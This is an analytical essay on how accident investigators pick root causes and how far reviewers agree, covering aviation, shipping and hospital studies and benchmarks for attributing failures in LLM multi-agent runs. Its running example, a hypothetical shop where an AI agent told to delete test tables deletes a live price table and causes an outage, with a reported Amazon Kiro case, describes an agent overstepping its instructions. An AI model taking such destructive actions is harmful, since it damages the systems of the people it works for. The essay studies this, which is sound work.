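Investigators usually work backward from the damage, and what they call the root cause depends on where they stop. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in engineered systems, lists several reasons for stopping, some of them from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because it deviates from a standard, or because it is the first one that seems to have a remedy. They may also stop because the evidence runs out or because going further back might embarrass the organization. Rasmussen also thought that investigators find it hard to trace a cause back "through" a person, which would explain why they so often stop at the operator.

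These rules give different answers for the shop. An investigator who works backward from the accident and stops at the first thing they can fix will name the slow alert. Leveson gives a draft NASA definition as an example of this rule, but the definition describes the root cause as the first controllable act or omission along the chain leading to the accident. Read literally, that means starting at the beginning of the chain, and the investigator would name the permissions. An investigator who looks for a departure from instructions will name the agent, which was supposed to delete test tables but deleted a live one, and only this finding adds a fault to the agent's record.

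However, a departure from a rule is not automatically a cause. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, note that people at work routinely adapt or ignore written procedures, usually without harm. If the shop's engineers skip a step on the deployment checklist every day, the agent's skipping it before an outage does little to explain the outage. They also call human error a "safe" thing to look for, since an investigator with hindsight will always find some.

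An investigation that stops too early can mistake following orders for breaking a rule. In 1994 American forces shot down a US Army helicopter over northern Iraq. According to Leveson, the official report's chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency, but did not trace the events behind it. An independent account found that the American commander had made an exception for helicopters, so the pilots were following orders. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent by reading the commands it ran but not the standing instructions it was given.

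Time and convenience also determine where an inquiry ends. *What you find is not always what you fix* reports interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", where someone could apply a practical remedy. *The problem with root cause analysis* describes hospital review teams that have 60 days to finish in the UK and 45 in the US, and that may settle on a mutually convenient cause. These teams tend to leave out causes that the hospital cannot change.

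If companies do the same with agents, the label will depend on who investigates. When a shop rents its agent from a developer, only the shop can narrow the agent's permissions and only the developer can retrain it. Each could look for a cause it can fix, and the same outage would then count as a permissions problem in the shop's data and as a model error in the developer's.

Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software outages, adds that the engineers who built or run the failed system are often uncomfortable talking about mistakes and want the investigation to end. Some failures are also too complex to keep in one's head, so a simple cause is a relief.

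The choice of cause matters more when legal liability depends on it. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, both the company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without a safety disk in place. The company's lawyers argued that someone had let the water in on purpose. Leveson notes that the difference between a mistake and sabotage matters a great deal in court, though it hardly changes what made the plant dangerous.

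Investigators also bring an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sums up its effect on their findings as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Reiman and Rollenhagen cite a Swedish study in which investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to attribute events to individual error, while those in other industries paid more attention to the circumstances.

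The 1995 crash of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia, shows that the same facts can support several explanations. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed "R" into the flight computer. That letter selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward the mountains. Nobody disputes these two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of what connects them. Two are that the crew did not check the new course and did not have the second pilot verify the entry. The others are a mismatch between the chart and the computer, poor feedback from the computer, gaps in the airline's training, the chart maker's failure to warn airlines, and the lack of an international standard. All seven are plausible, so someone who keeps only one could blame the pilot or the computer's database.

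### What the critics of root causes claim

Safety researchers have criticized the idea of a root cause for decades. They claim that no single cause exists, that investigators construct the causes they report, and that naming one cause hinders learning. These claims often appear together but need different evidence.

The physician Richard Cook argues most directly that accidents have more than one cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he calls naming a root cause after an accident "fundamentally wrong". His reason is that complex systems have many layers of defense, so they fail only when several small faults combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. The shop outage fits this description, as most serious outages probably do. All four factors are still real, though, and one may matter more than the others for a particular purpose. Someone deciding whether to keep the agent, for example,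 will care most about how often it writes scripts like that one.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, returns to the Cali crash to argue that investigators construct causes. The official inquiry found that the crew had been in a hurry, and as evidence it quoted remarks from more than half an hour of flight, each of which had its own context. Dekker argues that the investigators created the pattern by putting these remarks side by side. He also objects to counterfactuals as explanations, because they show what could have prevented the accident but not why the crew's actions made sense to them. Similarly, an agent's developers may be right that it should have checked whether anything still used the table, and still not know why it didn't.

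Hollnagel takes a similar view in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, calling the determination of a cause a social or psychological process rather than an objective one. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, goes further and concludes that after an accident there is no truth, only versions. That seems too strong. The Cali example shows that people choose which cause to report, but all seven explanations have to fit the same two events. At the shop, the log shows which command deleted the table, so an investigator who blamed a power cut would be wrong. An engineer could also rerun the script on a test system with narrower permissions to see whether it still deletes the table.

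Most of the evidence on whether naming one cause hinders learning comes from individual cases. Leveson's best example is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it. The pilot managed to land. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the plane's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

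The recommendations came before the second crash, so this example is less open to the charge of hindsight than most stories like it. It is less clear as an argument against investigations, because the investigators had recognized the design problem but the manufacturer could still choose a narrower cause.

Leaving a factor out of the list of causes can have consequences too. In 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a proposed fix for the flight control computers, but because nobody had labeled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents, the fix was only recommended, and the airline put it off.

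A hospital case in *The problem with root cause analysis* is weaker evidence against seeking a single cause than it looks. A patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The review blamed the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check, and the hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon there implanted the wrong lens in another patient. The review had named two causes, so the second error probably owes more to weak remedies than to a search for a single cause.

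Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare fixing one cause at a time to a game of whack-a-mole. Cook thinks such fixes make systems more complex and so create new ways to fail, but he offers no measurements. Rasmussen argues that if one trigger had been removed, another would have set off the accident later. At Bhopal, the plant had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, raised the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C, and halved its maintenance and operating staff. Without the worker's omission there might have been no leak that night, but Leveson believes something else would eventually have caused one. Whether the omission counts as a cause again depends on which event one wants to explain, since it passes the counterfactual test for that leak but may fail it for a leak of some kind. If the shop would eventually have lost a table with any agent or engineer, replacing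 the agent won't help much.

### What the defenders reply

Many investigators already work with several causes. The psychologist James Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents happening when the holes line up. Some holes are unsafe acts by people on the spot, and others are latent conditions, such as a bad management decision that may do no harm for years. Leveson calls this a new version of an old model in which accidents resemble a row of falling dominoes, and says it assumes a single root cause.

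Hopkins replies that Leveson confuses two kinds of cause. A falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas a hole in one slice does nothing to the slice behind it. Each hole is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. Reason also traces errors by front-line staff back to the organization. Hopkins seems right about this, and the gap between Reason and Cook is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests.

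Hopkins also accepts that the holes may share an origin. At the shop, the broad permissions and the missing review could both come from a decision to treat the agent as an extension of the engineer who uses it, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro. An investigator could then reasonably list that decision first in the report, without denying that the other factors were necessary.

Dekker doubts that people can reason back from an accident to its causes, since the past never fully determines the future. Hopkins replies that investigators don't have to predict anything. They only need to find conditions that would have prevented the accident had they been different, so that someone can change them. Hindsight helps with this because it reveals things that nobody could see at the time, though Hopkins accepts that it becomes a source of bias when people use the findings to allocate blame. His defense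 of hindsight therefore works for a review meant to prevent the next outage, but not for scoring, because labeling an agent as at fault assigns blame.

*On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* gives evidence against the complaint that investigations stop as soon as they find someone to blame. For the paper, Holloway and Johnson separately classified the causes in 114 major reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from 1996 to 2004. Both attributed about half of the causes to organizations and just under a third to individuals. Holloway found 16 reports that cited individuals without citing any organization, and Johnson found 15. They left out the board's shorter reports, though, and reports by a specialist agency with time to investigate may be a poor guide to those a software team writes the week after an outage.

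The NTSB distinguishes probable causes from contributing factors. The counts for its 21 highway reports show how a list of causes changes when someone shortens it. Each analyst found more than four causes per report on average, and the table gives the share that each analyst assigned to human error and to design.

| Type of cause | All causes (Holloway / Johnson) | Probable causes only (Holloway / Johnson) |
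|---|---|---|
| Human error | 34% / 31% | 45% / 43% |
| Design | 14% / 20% | 2% / 8% |

The investigators had recorded the design faults, mostly as contributing factors. Anyone who built a data set from the probable causes alone would leave out most of those faults, and drivers would look worse. Agents could also look worse if a data set kept only the headline of each postmortem.

The last reply is that an organization can't act on an infinite list of causes, and Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that someone has the power to control. *The problem with root cause analysis* criticizes the method but calls it promising and says that reviews should not ignore blatant neglect. The shop, like Amazon after the Kiro outage, can tighten its safeguards without choosing a single factor as the real cause, which only the scoring requires.

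### The responsible step in an agent's run

Researchers who study failures of AI agents face the same choice on a smaller scale. When several agents work on a task together and fail, the researchers want to name the agent and the step responsible, which they call failure attribution. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the definition from a benchmark called Who&When. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′(i) be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the agents continue from there. In a failed run,

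step i is a decisive error if Z(τ′(i)) = 0

This is the counterfactual test again, and again several steps can pass it. Suppose that the shop's agent was really a team of three. A planner lists the tables at step 1, a coder writes the script at step 2 and an operator runs it at step 3. A better list would have saved the price table. So would a coder who left that table out, or an operator who refused to delete it. Liao and colleagues follow the benchmark's protocol and take the earliest such step:

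i* = min { i : step i is a decisive error }

The planner therefore gets the blame. Unless the scorer accepts several causes, a diagnosis that names the coder's step counts as wrong, even though correcting that step would also have prevented the outage. The convention makes some sense because an early repair saves the most wasted work. But it can put too much blame on a planner for a small mistake that any careful operator would have caught. The result also depends on what the other agents would have done. If the coder would have searched for tables by name whatever the planner's list contained, correcting step 1 would not have prevented the outage, and the earliest decisive error would be step 2.

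An investigator could also define the responsible step as the first visible sign of failure, or as the point after which no correction could have prevented the failure.

| Target | Where it falls in the shop outage |
|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Step 1, when the planner lists the tables |
| First visible sign | 14:05, when the operator runs the script and the checkout stops |
| Failure becomes inevitable | 14:35, when the delayed copy deletes the table |

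The failure became visible at 14:05 and inevitable at 14:35, when no agent was doing anything. If "failure" means any interruption at all, it was already inevitable at 14:05. The three targets have different uses. A developer can use the earliest decisive error to find where to make a repair, and the time between the failure becoming visible and becoming inevitable is how long a monitor had to step in. The point of inevitability is probably the hardest to judge, because hindsight bias makes failures look inevitable sooner than they were.

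The step where a failure becomes visible is the easiest to find, but often the least fair to blame. Liao and colleagues call this step the "final failure symptom"; a wrong final answer is one example. A scorer who used it as the label would mostly blame whichever agent writes the answers. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, uses it only as a starting point for tracing the error back. They also distinguish the decisive error from the source of an error that spread through the run, since the two are not always the same.

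EMFA then has a language model judge whether a minimal repair to each candidate step would have made the run succeed. It does not run the agents again, and the experts who labeled Who&When also relied on judgment, so both the answer and the label depend on an imagined repair. When several repairs seem to work, EMFA applies fixed rules about responsibility, much like an investigator's stop rules. For instance, they separate the agent that wrote a plan from the one that carried it out. EMFA beat the previous best methods at naming the step by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of the benchmark. These gains measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, so they don't show whether the earliest step is the right one to blame.

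The definition also limits causes to steps that an agent took, so a benchmark that uses it always attributes the failure to an agent. It could not include Amazon's finding that a misconfigured role was the cause in the Kiro case. Of the four factors in the shop outage, only the faulty change could be labeled as the cause.

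## How far human investigators agree

When a failure has several real causes, two careful investigators can name different ones. Researchers in aviation, shipping and medicine have measured how often this happens, and their results range from good agreement to almost none. Much of the difference seems to come from the task. Reviewers agree fairly well when they sort causes that someone else has found, and less well when they have to find the causes themselves or decide whether the failure was preventable. The studies also differ in field, training and statistics, so the most useful ones for comparing tasks are the few in which the same people did two different tasks.

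### Sorting causes that are already on paper

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a list of 19 categories of human and organizational causes of accidents, such as decision errors and inadequate supervision. Coders mostly apply it to causes already listed in a finished investigation report.

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course to sort 95 causes from real accidents into the system's 19 categories. The professionals were consistent enough for the researchers to call the system reliable. When they repeated the task two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more than with each other. But agreement on five of the categories fell below the usual minimum, including decision errors and skill-based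 errors, which are slips in routine work. A reviewer would have to choose between these two categories when an agent deletes the wrong table.

The test was probably easier than everyday coding because the researchers had picked five causes to fit each category. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) describes a trial closer to normal work, in military air traffic control. Controllers and human factors specialists trained themselves from a workbook, read 14 incident reports and coded the findings. Consensus on the categories was low in both groups, so knowing the theory behind the system did not help much. The shorter training may partly explain why agreement was lower than in the earlier test. Reading full reports may also have contributed, since someone who knows the whole story can interpret a finding in more than one way.

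*HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) tested an even harder task, because participants had to find the causes of an accident as well as sort them. The study used the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS, which added 147 detailed codes. The participants, 123 naval aviators training as safety officers, each read an account of a real airplane or helicopter accident and marked every code that applied.

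O'Connor measured agreement on each code by comparing the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would give. For a yes-or-no code that a share p of the aviators marked, the measure comes to

agreement = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

apart from a small correction for sample size. It is 0 when half of the aviators mark a code and 1 when all or none do. O'Connor set the bar at 0.6, which a code passes only if about 89% of the aviators give the same answer. No code that at least half of them marked passed in either accident. The closest, a code for inadequate oversight by commanders, got 87.7% of the votes and scored 0.56. Among the codes that most aviators rejected, 72% passed for the airplane and 88% for the helicopter.

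Two psychologists had also agreed on a reference answer, in which they marked 21 codes for the airplane accident. The aviators agreed with them more often than chance on only six of those codes and disagreed significantly on eight. O'Connor blames overlapping codes. For example, the official definition of "complacency" mentions an attitude of overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. Some of the disagreement is therefore about words, though a data set of causes would still record it as different causes.

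Overall agreement can look high because many codes plainly don't apply. Suppose two reviewers each mark ten of the 147 codes and have five in common. They agree on those five and on the 132 that neither marked, so their overall agreement is 137 of 147, or 93%. But they agree on only a third of the 15 codes that at least one of them marked.

In a letter to a journal, Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, complained that a review by the creators of HFACS had listed O'Connor's study and two similar ones as evidence of reliability because of such overall figures. Scott Shappell, one of those creators and a co-author of the study by Ergai and colleagues, replied that the 147 codes are not part of HFACS. Shappell also listed several flaws in the unfavorable studies, including that coders had to identify the causes before classifying them. That is a fair defense of the classification,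 but it does little to help anyone who needs a reliable label, because someone has to identify the causes first. According to Burnham, the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the results were unreliable.

### Finding the causes

Giving investigators the same accident and the same method is the cleanest way to test how far they agree. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway (2012) did this in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators* to study how individuals differ when they work independently.

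*Effects of the Background and Experience on the Experts' Judgments* (Hyttinen, Mazaheri and Kujala, 2014) is a similar study of ships that ran aground. The organizers sent four official Finnish accident reports to six mariners and six maritime researchers, who each listed the causes of each accident. The organizers grouped the answers into 22 categories, and the participants then drew a diagram for each accident, with arrows from cause to cause and finally to the grounding. No two diagrams of the same accident were identical, and some had no cause in common.

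Part of this variety comes from differences in effort. Nobody told the participants how many causes to include, and their diagrams contained from one to eleven. But the participants read finished reports in which professional investigators had already set out what happened. People starting from radar logs and interviews would probably differ more.

The participants' background also mattered. When the MV EMSRunner ran aground in 2009, all six mariners named an inadequate route plan as a cause, and none of the researchers did. Across the four accidents, mariners more often chose navigation and crew causes, while researchers more often chose organizational and environmental ones. The two groups still ranked the categories in a broadly similar order (a correlation of 0.71), and Hyttinen and colleagues found neither group superior. An automated investigator that named the route plan would have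 been scored correct against the mariners' labels but wrong against the researchers'.

A more structured method improves agreement less than one might hope. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares three methods on a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. AcciMap arranges the contributing factors by level, from the equipment up to the government, and links them. Leveson's STAMP-CAST treats an accident as a failure of control and feedback. AcciNet, the newest, attaches the factors to a network of tasks. Thirty safety practitioners used each method twice, four weeks apart. They received a ready-made list of factors, so they only had to place, link or classify them.

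The table gives the average share of one analysis's entries that also appeared in the other analysis. The researchers wanted at least 0.80.

| Task | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Two different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: place factors at a level | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| AcciMap: draw links between factors | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| STAMP-CAST: assign factors to a control | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| STAMP-CAST: classify the failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |
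| AcciNet: assign factors to a task | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet: classify the factors | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The second column covers only ten experienced analysts at the second session, which may be why it is higher than the first in one row. The AcciMap rows are the most informative because the same people did both tasks on the same accident. They were fairly consistent about where a factor belonged but not about what it had led to, and after a month they redrew only about a third of their own links. Reference labels record claims that one thing caused another, and these links were the least repeatable part of the analysis.

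The paper summarizes two earlier studies in which analysts had to identify the factors themselves. In 2019, researchers compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. The causes overlapped by 65% between analysts who used STAMP-CAST and by 38% between those who used AcciMap, but by as little as 8% between analysts who used different methods. The choice of method may therefore have affected the findings more than the choice of analyst. In 2022, three teams applied AcciMap to a healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed more on what had happened at the bedside than on the organization's role.

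### Judging whether it was preventable

Hospitals often also ask whether better care would have prevented the harm. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a Dutch hospital's review committee to rejudge 50 of its old cases, all of patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. The committee first decided whether the patient had suffered an adverse event (unintended harm resulting from care). If so, it decided whether the event was potentially preventable, what had caused it, and whether it had contributed to the death.

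| Question | Cases compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an adverse event occur? | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Was it preventable? | 23 | 65% | 0.32 |
| What was the preventable cause? | 9 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Did it contribute to the death? | 22 | 95% | 0 |

Klein and colleagues did not calculate the last kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts. The row on causes provides very little evidence, because the uncertainty range for nine cases runs from 0 to 1. Those nine were also the easier cases, which the committee had called preventable both times.

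The first two rows cover two questions put to the same committee about the same records, so differences in training or field can't explain the gap between the rows. In the first round, the committee called 17 of the 23 events preventable. In the second, it reversed its judgment on seven of those 17 and on one of the other six. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented the case in both rounds and 0.03 when a different specialist presented it in the second. Each kappa is based on about a dozen cases and their ranges overlap, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

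Klein and colleagues suspect that reviewers disagreed because they lacked a clear definition of "preventable". The committee counted an event as preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it. A reviewer who imagines enough possible measures could call nearly any event preventable by that standard, and judging "in retrospect" encourages hindsight bias.

A larger comparison gives similar results. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about 1,000 reviews of 302 deaths, in which trained doctors rated how preventable each death was. It split the variation in the ratings into differences between cases, differences in reviewers' strictness, and everything else. On a five-point scale, differences between cases accounted for 27% of the variation in Britain and 23% in the US. This share is the reliability of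 a single review. The rest is noise. A small part of it comes from some reviewers being stricter than others, but most comes from reviewers reacting to individual cases in ways that their general strictness doesn't predict.

Averaging several reviews reduces the noise. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, averaging two reviews gives a reliability of 0.40, and averaging twelve gives 0.80, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues set for a decision about a single death. Few software teams could carry out twelve independent reviews of every incident. A company that wants only an average rate needs fewer reviews per case, because it can also average over cases.

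The noise also inflates the number of apparent failures. In the British data, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9% of reviews. After the researchers removed the estimated noise, fewer than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. So when one reviewer calls a death preventable, the average reviewer usually would not. A fault rate that counts every incident in which a single reviewer blamed the agent could be too high for the same reason.

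Anesthesiologists don't do much better when they judge each other's care. In a 1996 study, 30 of them reviewed 103 malpractice claims in pairs, and in 62% of the claims the two reviewers agreed on whether the care was appropriate. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) sounds more encouraging. It found that 42 anesthesiologists reviewing 48 reports agreed more than chance alone would explain (p < 0.0001), both on whether the care was appropriate and on whether there had been human error.

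The two anesthesia studies can both be right, because that probability shows only that reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict. Two reviewers who each blame the agent half the time and agree on 55% of 2,000 incidents would pass the same test with a kappa of only 0.10.

The 1988 study also found no sign that a reviewer's experience or type of practice affected agreement. *Peer review of the quality of care* did find an effect of training, with systematic differences between physicians and nurse practitioners. Its reviewers agreed more about how patients had fared than about how well staff had managed them, and no measure of management had a reliability above 0.40. A reviewer who judges an agent's conduct is also judging management rather than outcome.

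### Why kappa falls when a verdict is rare

In the last row of the table from Klein and colleagues, the two rounds agreed on 21 of 22 cases (95%), but kappa is 0. The committee said "contributed to the death" 21 times in the first round and 22 times in the second. Anyone who gave that answer every time, without reading the records, would also agree with the first round in 21 of 22 cases. Chance agreement is therefore also 95%, so the observed agreement is no better than chance. The committee may have judged all 22 cases correctly, but the data can't show that it was able to tell the two kinds of case apart.

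The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever one verdict is rare. Suppose two reviewers of AI agents each recognize 80% of the incidents in which the agent was at fault and wrongly blame it in 5% of the others, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens as real faults become rarer.

| Incidents with the agent truly at fault | Raw agreement | Kappa | "At fault" verdicts that are correct |
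|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 | 94% |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 | 46% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 | 14% |

The reviewers' skill is the same in every row. Raw agreement rises because they have more innocent cases to agree on, while kappa falls because a growing share of their accusations are false alarms, and independent false alarms seldom involve the same incident.

The last column suggests that the low kappa is a useful warning. When the agent is at fault in 1% of incidents, six out of seven accusations are wrong even though the reviewers are decent. Some people treat this fall in kappa as a defect and prefer statistics that avoid it, such as O'Connor's measure, which assumes that reviewers would agree half the time by chance. Kappa can't, however, rank reviewers who worked on different mixes of cases. The company in this example could raise its kappa from 0.10 to 0.58 just by testing its reviewers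 on a sample in which the agent was at fault in half of the incidents.

Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, provide a real case. Experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths in English hospitals and judged 3.6% of them avoidable. A second doctor reviewed 486 of the deaths, and kappa was 0.45. If both doctors call a share p of the deaths avoidable, the chance that the second confirms such a verdict by the first is

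p + kappa × (1 − p) = 0.036 + 0.45 × 0.964 ≈ 0.47

At that rate the two doctors would agree on 96% of all deaths, but the second would confirm fewer than half of the deaths that the first called avoidable. The first doctor would call only about 17 deaths in the sample avoidable, which helps explain why the uncertainty range for kappa is so wide, from 0.24 to 0.66.

This kappa is lower than the 0.64 for adverse events in the Dutch study, but the English doctors weren't necessarily less consistent. First-round reviewers found an adverse event in half of the Dutch cases, and such an even split makes a high kappa much easier to reach.

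### Agreement after discussion

Hospitals often let reviewers discuss a case before they reach a verdict, and software teams usually write a postmortem together. In a 2000 study that Klein and colleagues cite, 13 American physicians rated 95 hospital records on their own, then discussed them in pairs and rated them again. The researchers compared ratings within pairs and between pairs.

| Judgment | Within a pair, before → after | Across pairs, before → after |
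|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the harm? | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| How good was the care? | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Discussion made the two members of a pair agree much more with each other, but it hardly increased agreement between pairs. Agreement between pairs should also have risen if discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, so each pair seems to have settled on its own answer. Even before discussing a record, members of a pair agreed more than investigators from different pairs did, probably because they had learned each other's standards on earlier records.

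Agreement after a discussion therefore overstates how far the reviewers would have agreed independently, and how far another group would agree with them. When eight engineers sign a postmortem after a meeting, their signatures are closer to one opinion than to eight. The reference codes in O'Connor's study have the same limitation, since the psychologists chose them by consensus. To learn how repeatable a postmortem's finding is, a company would need a second team to investigate the same incident without talking to the first.

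The Dutch committee also reached its verdicts in meetings, and Klein and colleagues note that its kappa of 0.64 for adverse events is well above what the American pairs achieved. But the same committee made both sets of judgments, so the agreement could reflect its own habits, which a committee at another hospital might not share.

### Consistent and wrong

The simplest way to raise agreement is to adopt a strict rule. If all reviewers blame the agent whenever customers noticed the failure, and never otherwise, their kappa will be 1, but their verdicts will have little to do with the agent's conduct. Klein and colleagues call for a clearer definition of preventability, which would probably make verdicts more repeatable, as the convention of blaming the earliest decisive error does for failed agent runs. Whether it also made them more accurate would depend on the definition.

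Reviewers can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the cases. Ryder, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality*, studied US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. A hospital's peer review findings were strongly associated with those from the previous year but not with measures of its quality. The quality measures may have missed something the reviewers saw. A simpler explanation is that each hospital has its own customs about when to criticize a colleague, and these customs change more slowly than its care does.

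The formula that yields twelve reviews treats the average reviewer's view as the truth, so it doesn't account for any bias the reviewers share. Outcome bias is one reason Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as real probabilities.

A shared standard can also drift. The share of deaths that English doctors called avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012 and 2013. Hogan and colleagues list better care as only one of five possible reasons. The other four are that patients seemed sicker in the later period, doctors were more aware of do-not-resuscitate orders, the wording of the question had changed, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticize each other. Kappa compares reviewers who work under the same conditions, so it would not reveal these changes. If an agent's fault rate fell by a similar amount over three years, the agent might have improved,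 or its reviewers might have grown used to it.

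## How far people agree on why an AI agent failed

People often disagree about why an AI agent failed, even when they have a log of every step it took. To build benchmarks for failure attribution, researchers collect runs in which a team of agents failed at a task and ask people to read each log and name the responsible agent and step. The researchers then score automated methods against these answers. Two people reading the same log name the same agent about two-thirds of the time or somewhat more. They agree less often on the step, and in long runs less than half the time.

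*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows why the readers' task is hard. A user asks for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At steps 73 to 77 of 223, the agent in charge of lodging notes the prices of five properties and treats each nightly price as the total for two nights. The team picks a property listed at $317 a night, which costs $634 for the stay. With flights at $596, the trip comes to $1,230 before food. A verifying agent approves the budget, and a managing agent later corrects a different sum but not the lodging price.

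The benchmark attributes the failure to the lodging agent at step 73. That is sensible, but a careful reader could give other answers. The property the team chose appears at step 74, so correcting step 73 alone would not have kept the plan within budget. A reader could also trace the failure to the search result, which didn't show whether its prices were per night, or to the verifier, which had a chance to catch the mistake. The automatic checker failed the run for breaches of common sense and never tested the budget, so a reader who started from its verdict might have looked for a different error.

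### Three sets of labels

Who&When was the first of these benchmarks, and later work has borrowed a lot from it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had experts label 184 failed runs in three rounds. Each log first went to a single expert, who marked any doubtful label for the others to vote on and discuss. The experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, and initial disagreement on these averaged about 20%.

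The second figure covers only the doubtful labels, so the known disputes amount to between 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of all labels. Actual disagreement could be higher, because each confident label had only one reader at that stage, and an expert can be sure of a label that a colleague would reject.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark with 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Its three annotators had each spent at least a year developing and debugging such systems. They could see what each agent had been told, which Who&When's logs leave out, as well as what it produced. Krippendorff's alpha for their first, independent labels was 0.72 for which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for which step did.

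If alpha counts every pair of different steps as equally wrong, then

raw agreement = 1 − (1 − alpha) × chance disagreement

With dozens of steps to choose from, two annotators would probably disagree 90% to 100% of the time by chance, so an alpha of 0.64 means that they chose the same step about 64% to 68% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues don't say which version of alpha they used, and some versions give credit for near misses. Alpha also requires logs read by at least two annotators, but they divided the logs evenly among the annotators and don't report how many had a second reader.

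LongRCA Bench reports the most detail and the lowest agreement. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read logs of runs that average 156 steps, usually spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. In the main round, two or three students labeled each of 294 runs, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two students named the same role (the responsible agent's job in the team) in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%.

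| Distance between the two steps | All 310 pairs | 205 pairs naming the same role | 105 pairs naming different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

The second row is the smallest in the first column. It would be large if the readers had mostly found the same mistake and disagreed only about where it began. When two readers disagreed about the step, they were more than 20 steps apart in nearly two-thirds of cases. At that distance, they had probably settled on different explanations of the failure. Even among readers who blamed the same role, a quarter were that far apart.

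The 66.1% for roles also includes some luck. In the benchmark's customer-service runs there are only two roles, and one of them holds 82% of the final labels. Two people who guessed in those proportions would agree 71% of the time. In the travel runs, which have up to seven roles, they would agree only 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not correct for this, but their counts allow a rough estimate. If the 294 runs had the same mix of tasks as the whole benchmark, chance agreement on the role would be about 30%, and

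kappa ≈ (0.661 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304) ≈ 0.51

For the step, luck hardly matters in a run of 150 steps, so 40% is already close to the corrected figure.

The TraceElephant annotators agreed more, possibly because they had more experience, saw more of what the agents saw, and had shorter runs to judge (about 20 to 30 language model calls on average in two of the three systems). Missing evidence is certainly part of the problem in Who&When. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the logs provided.

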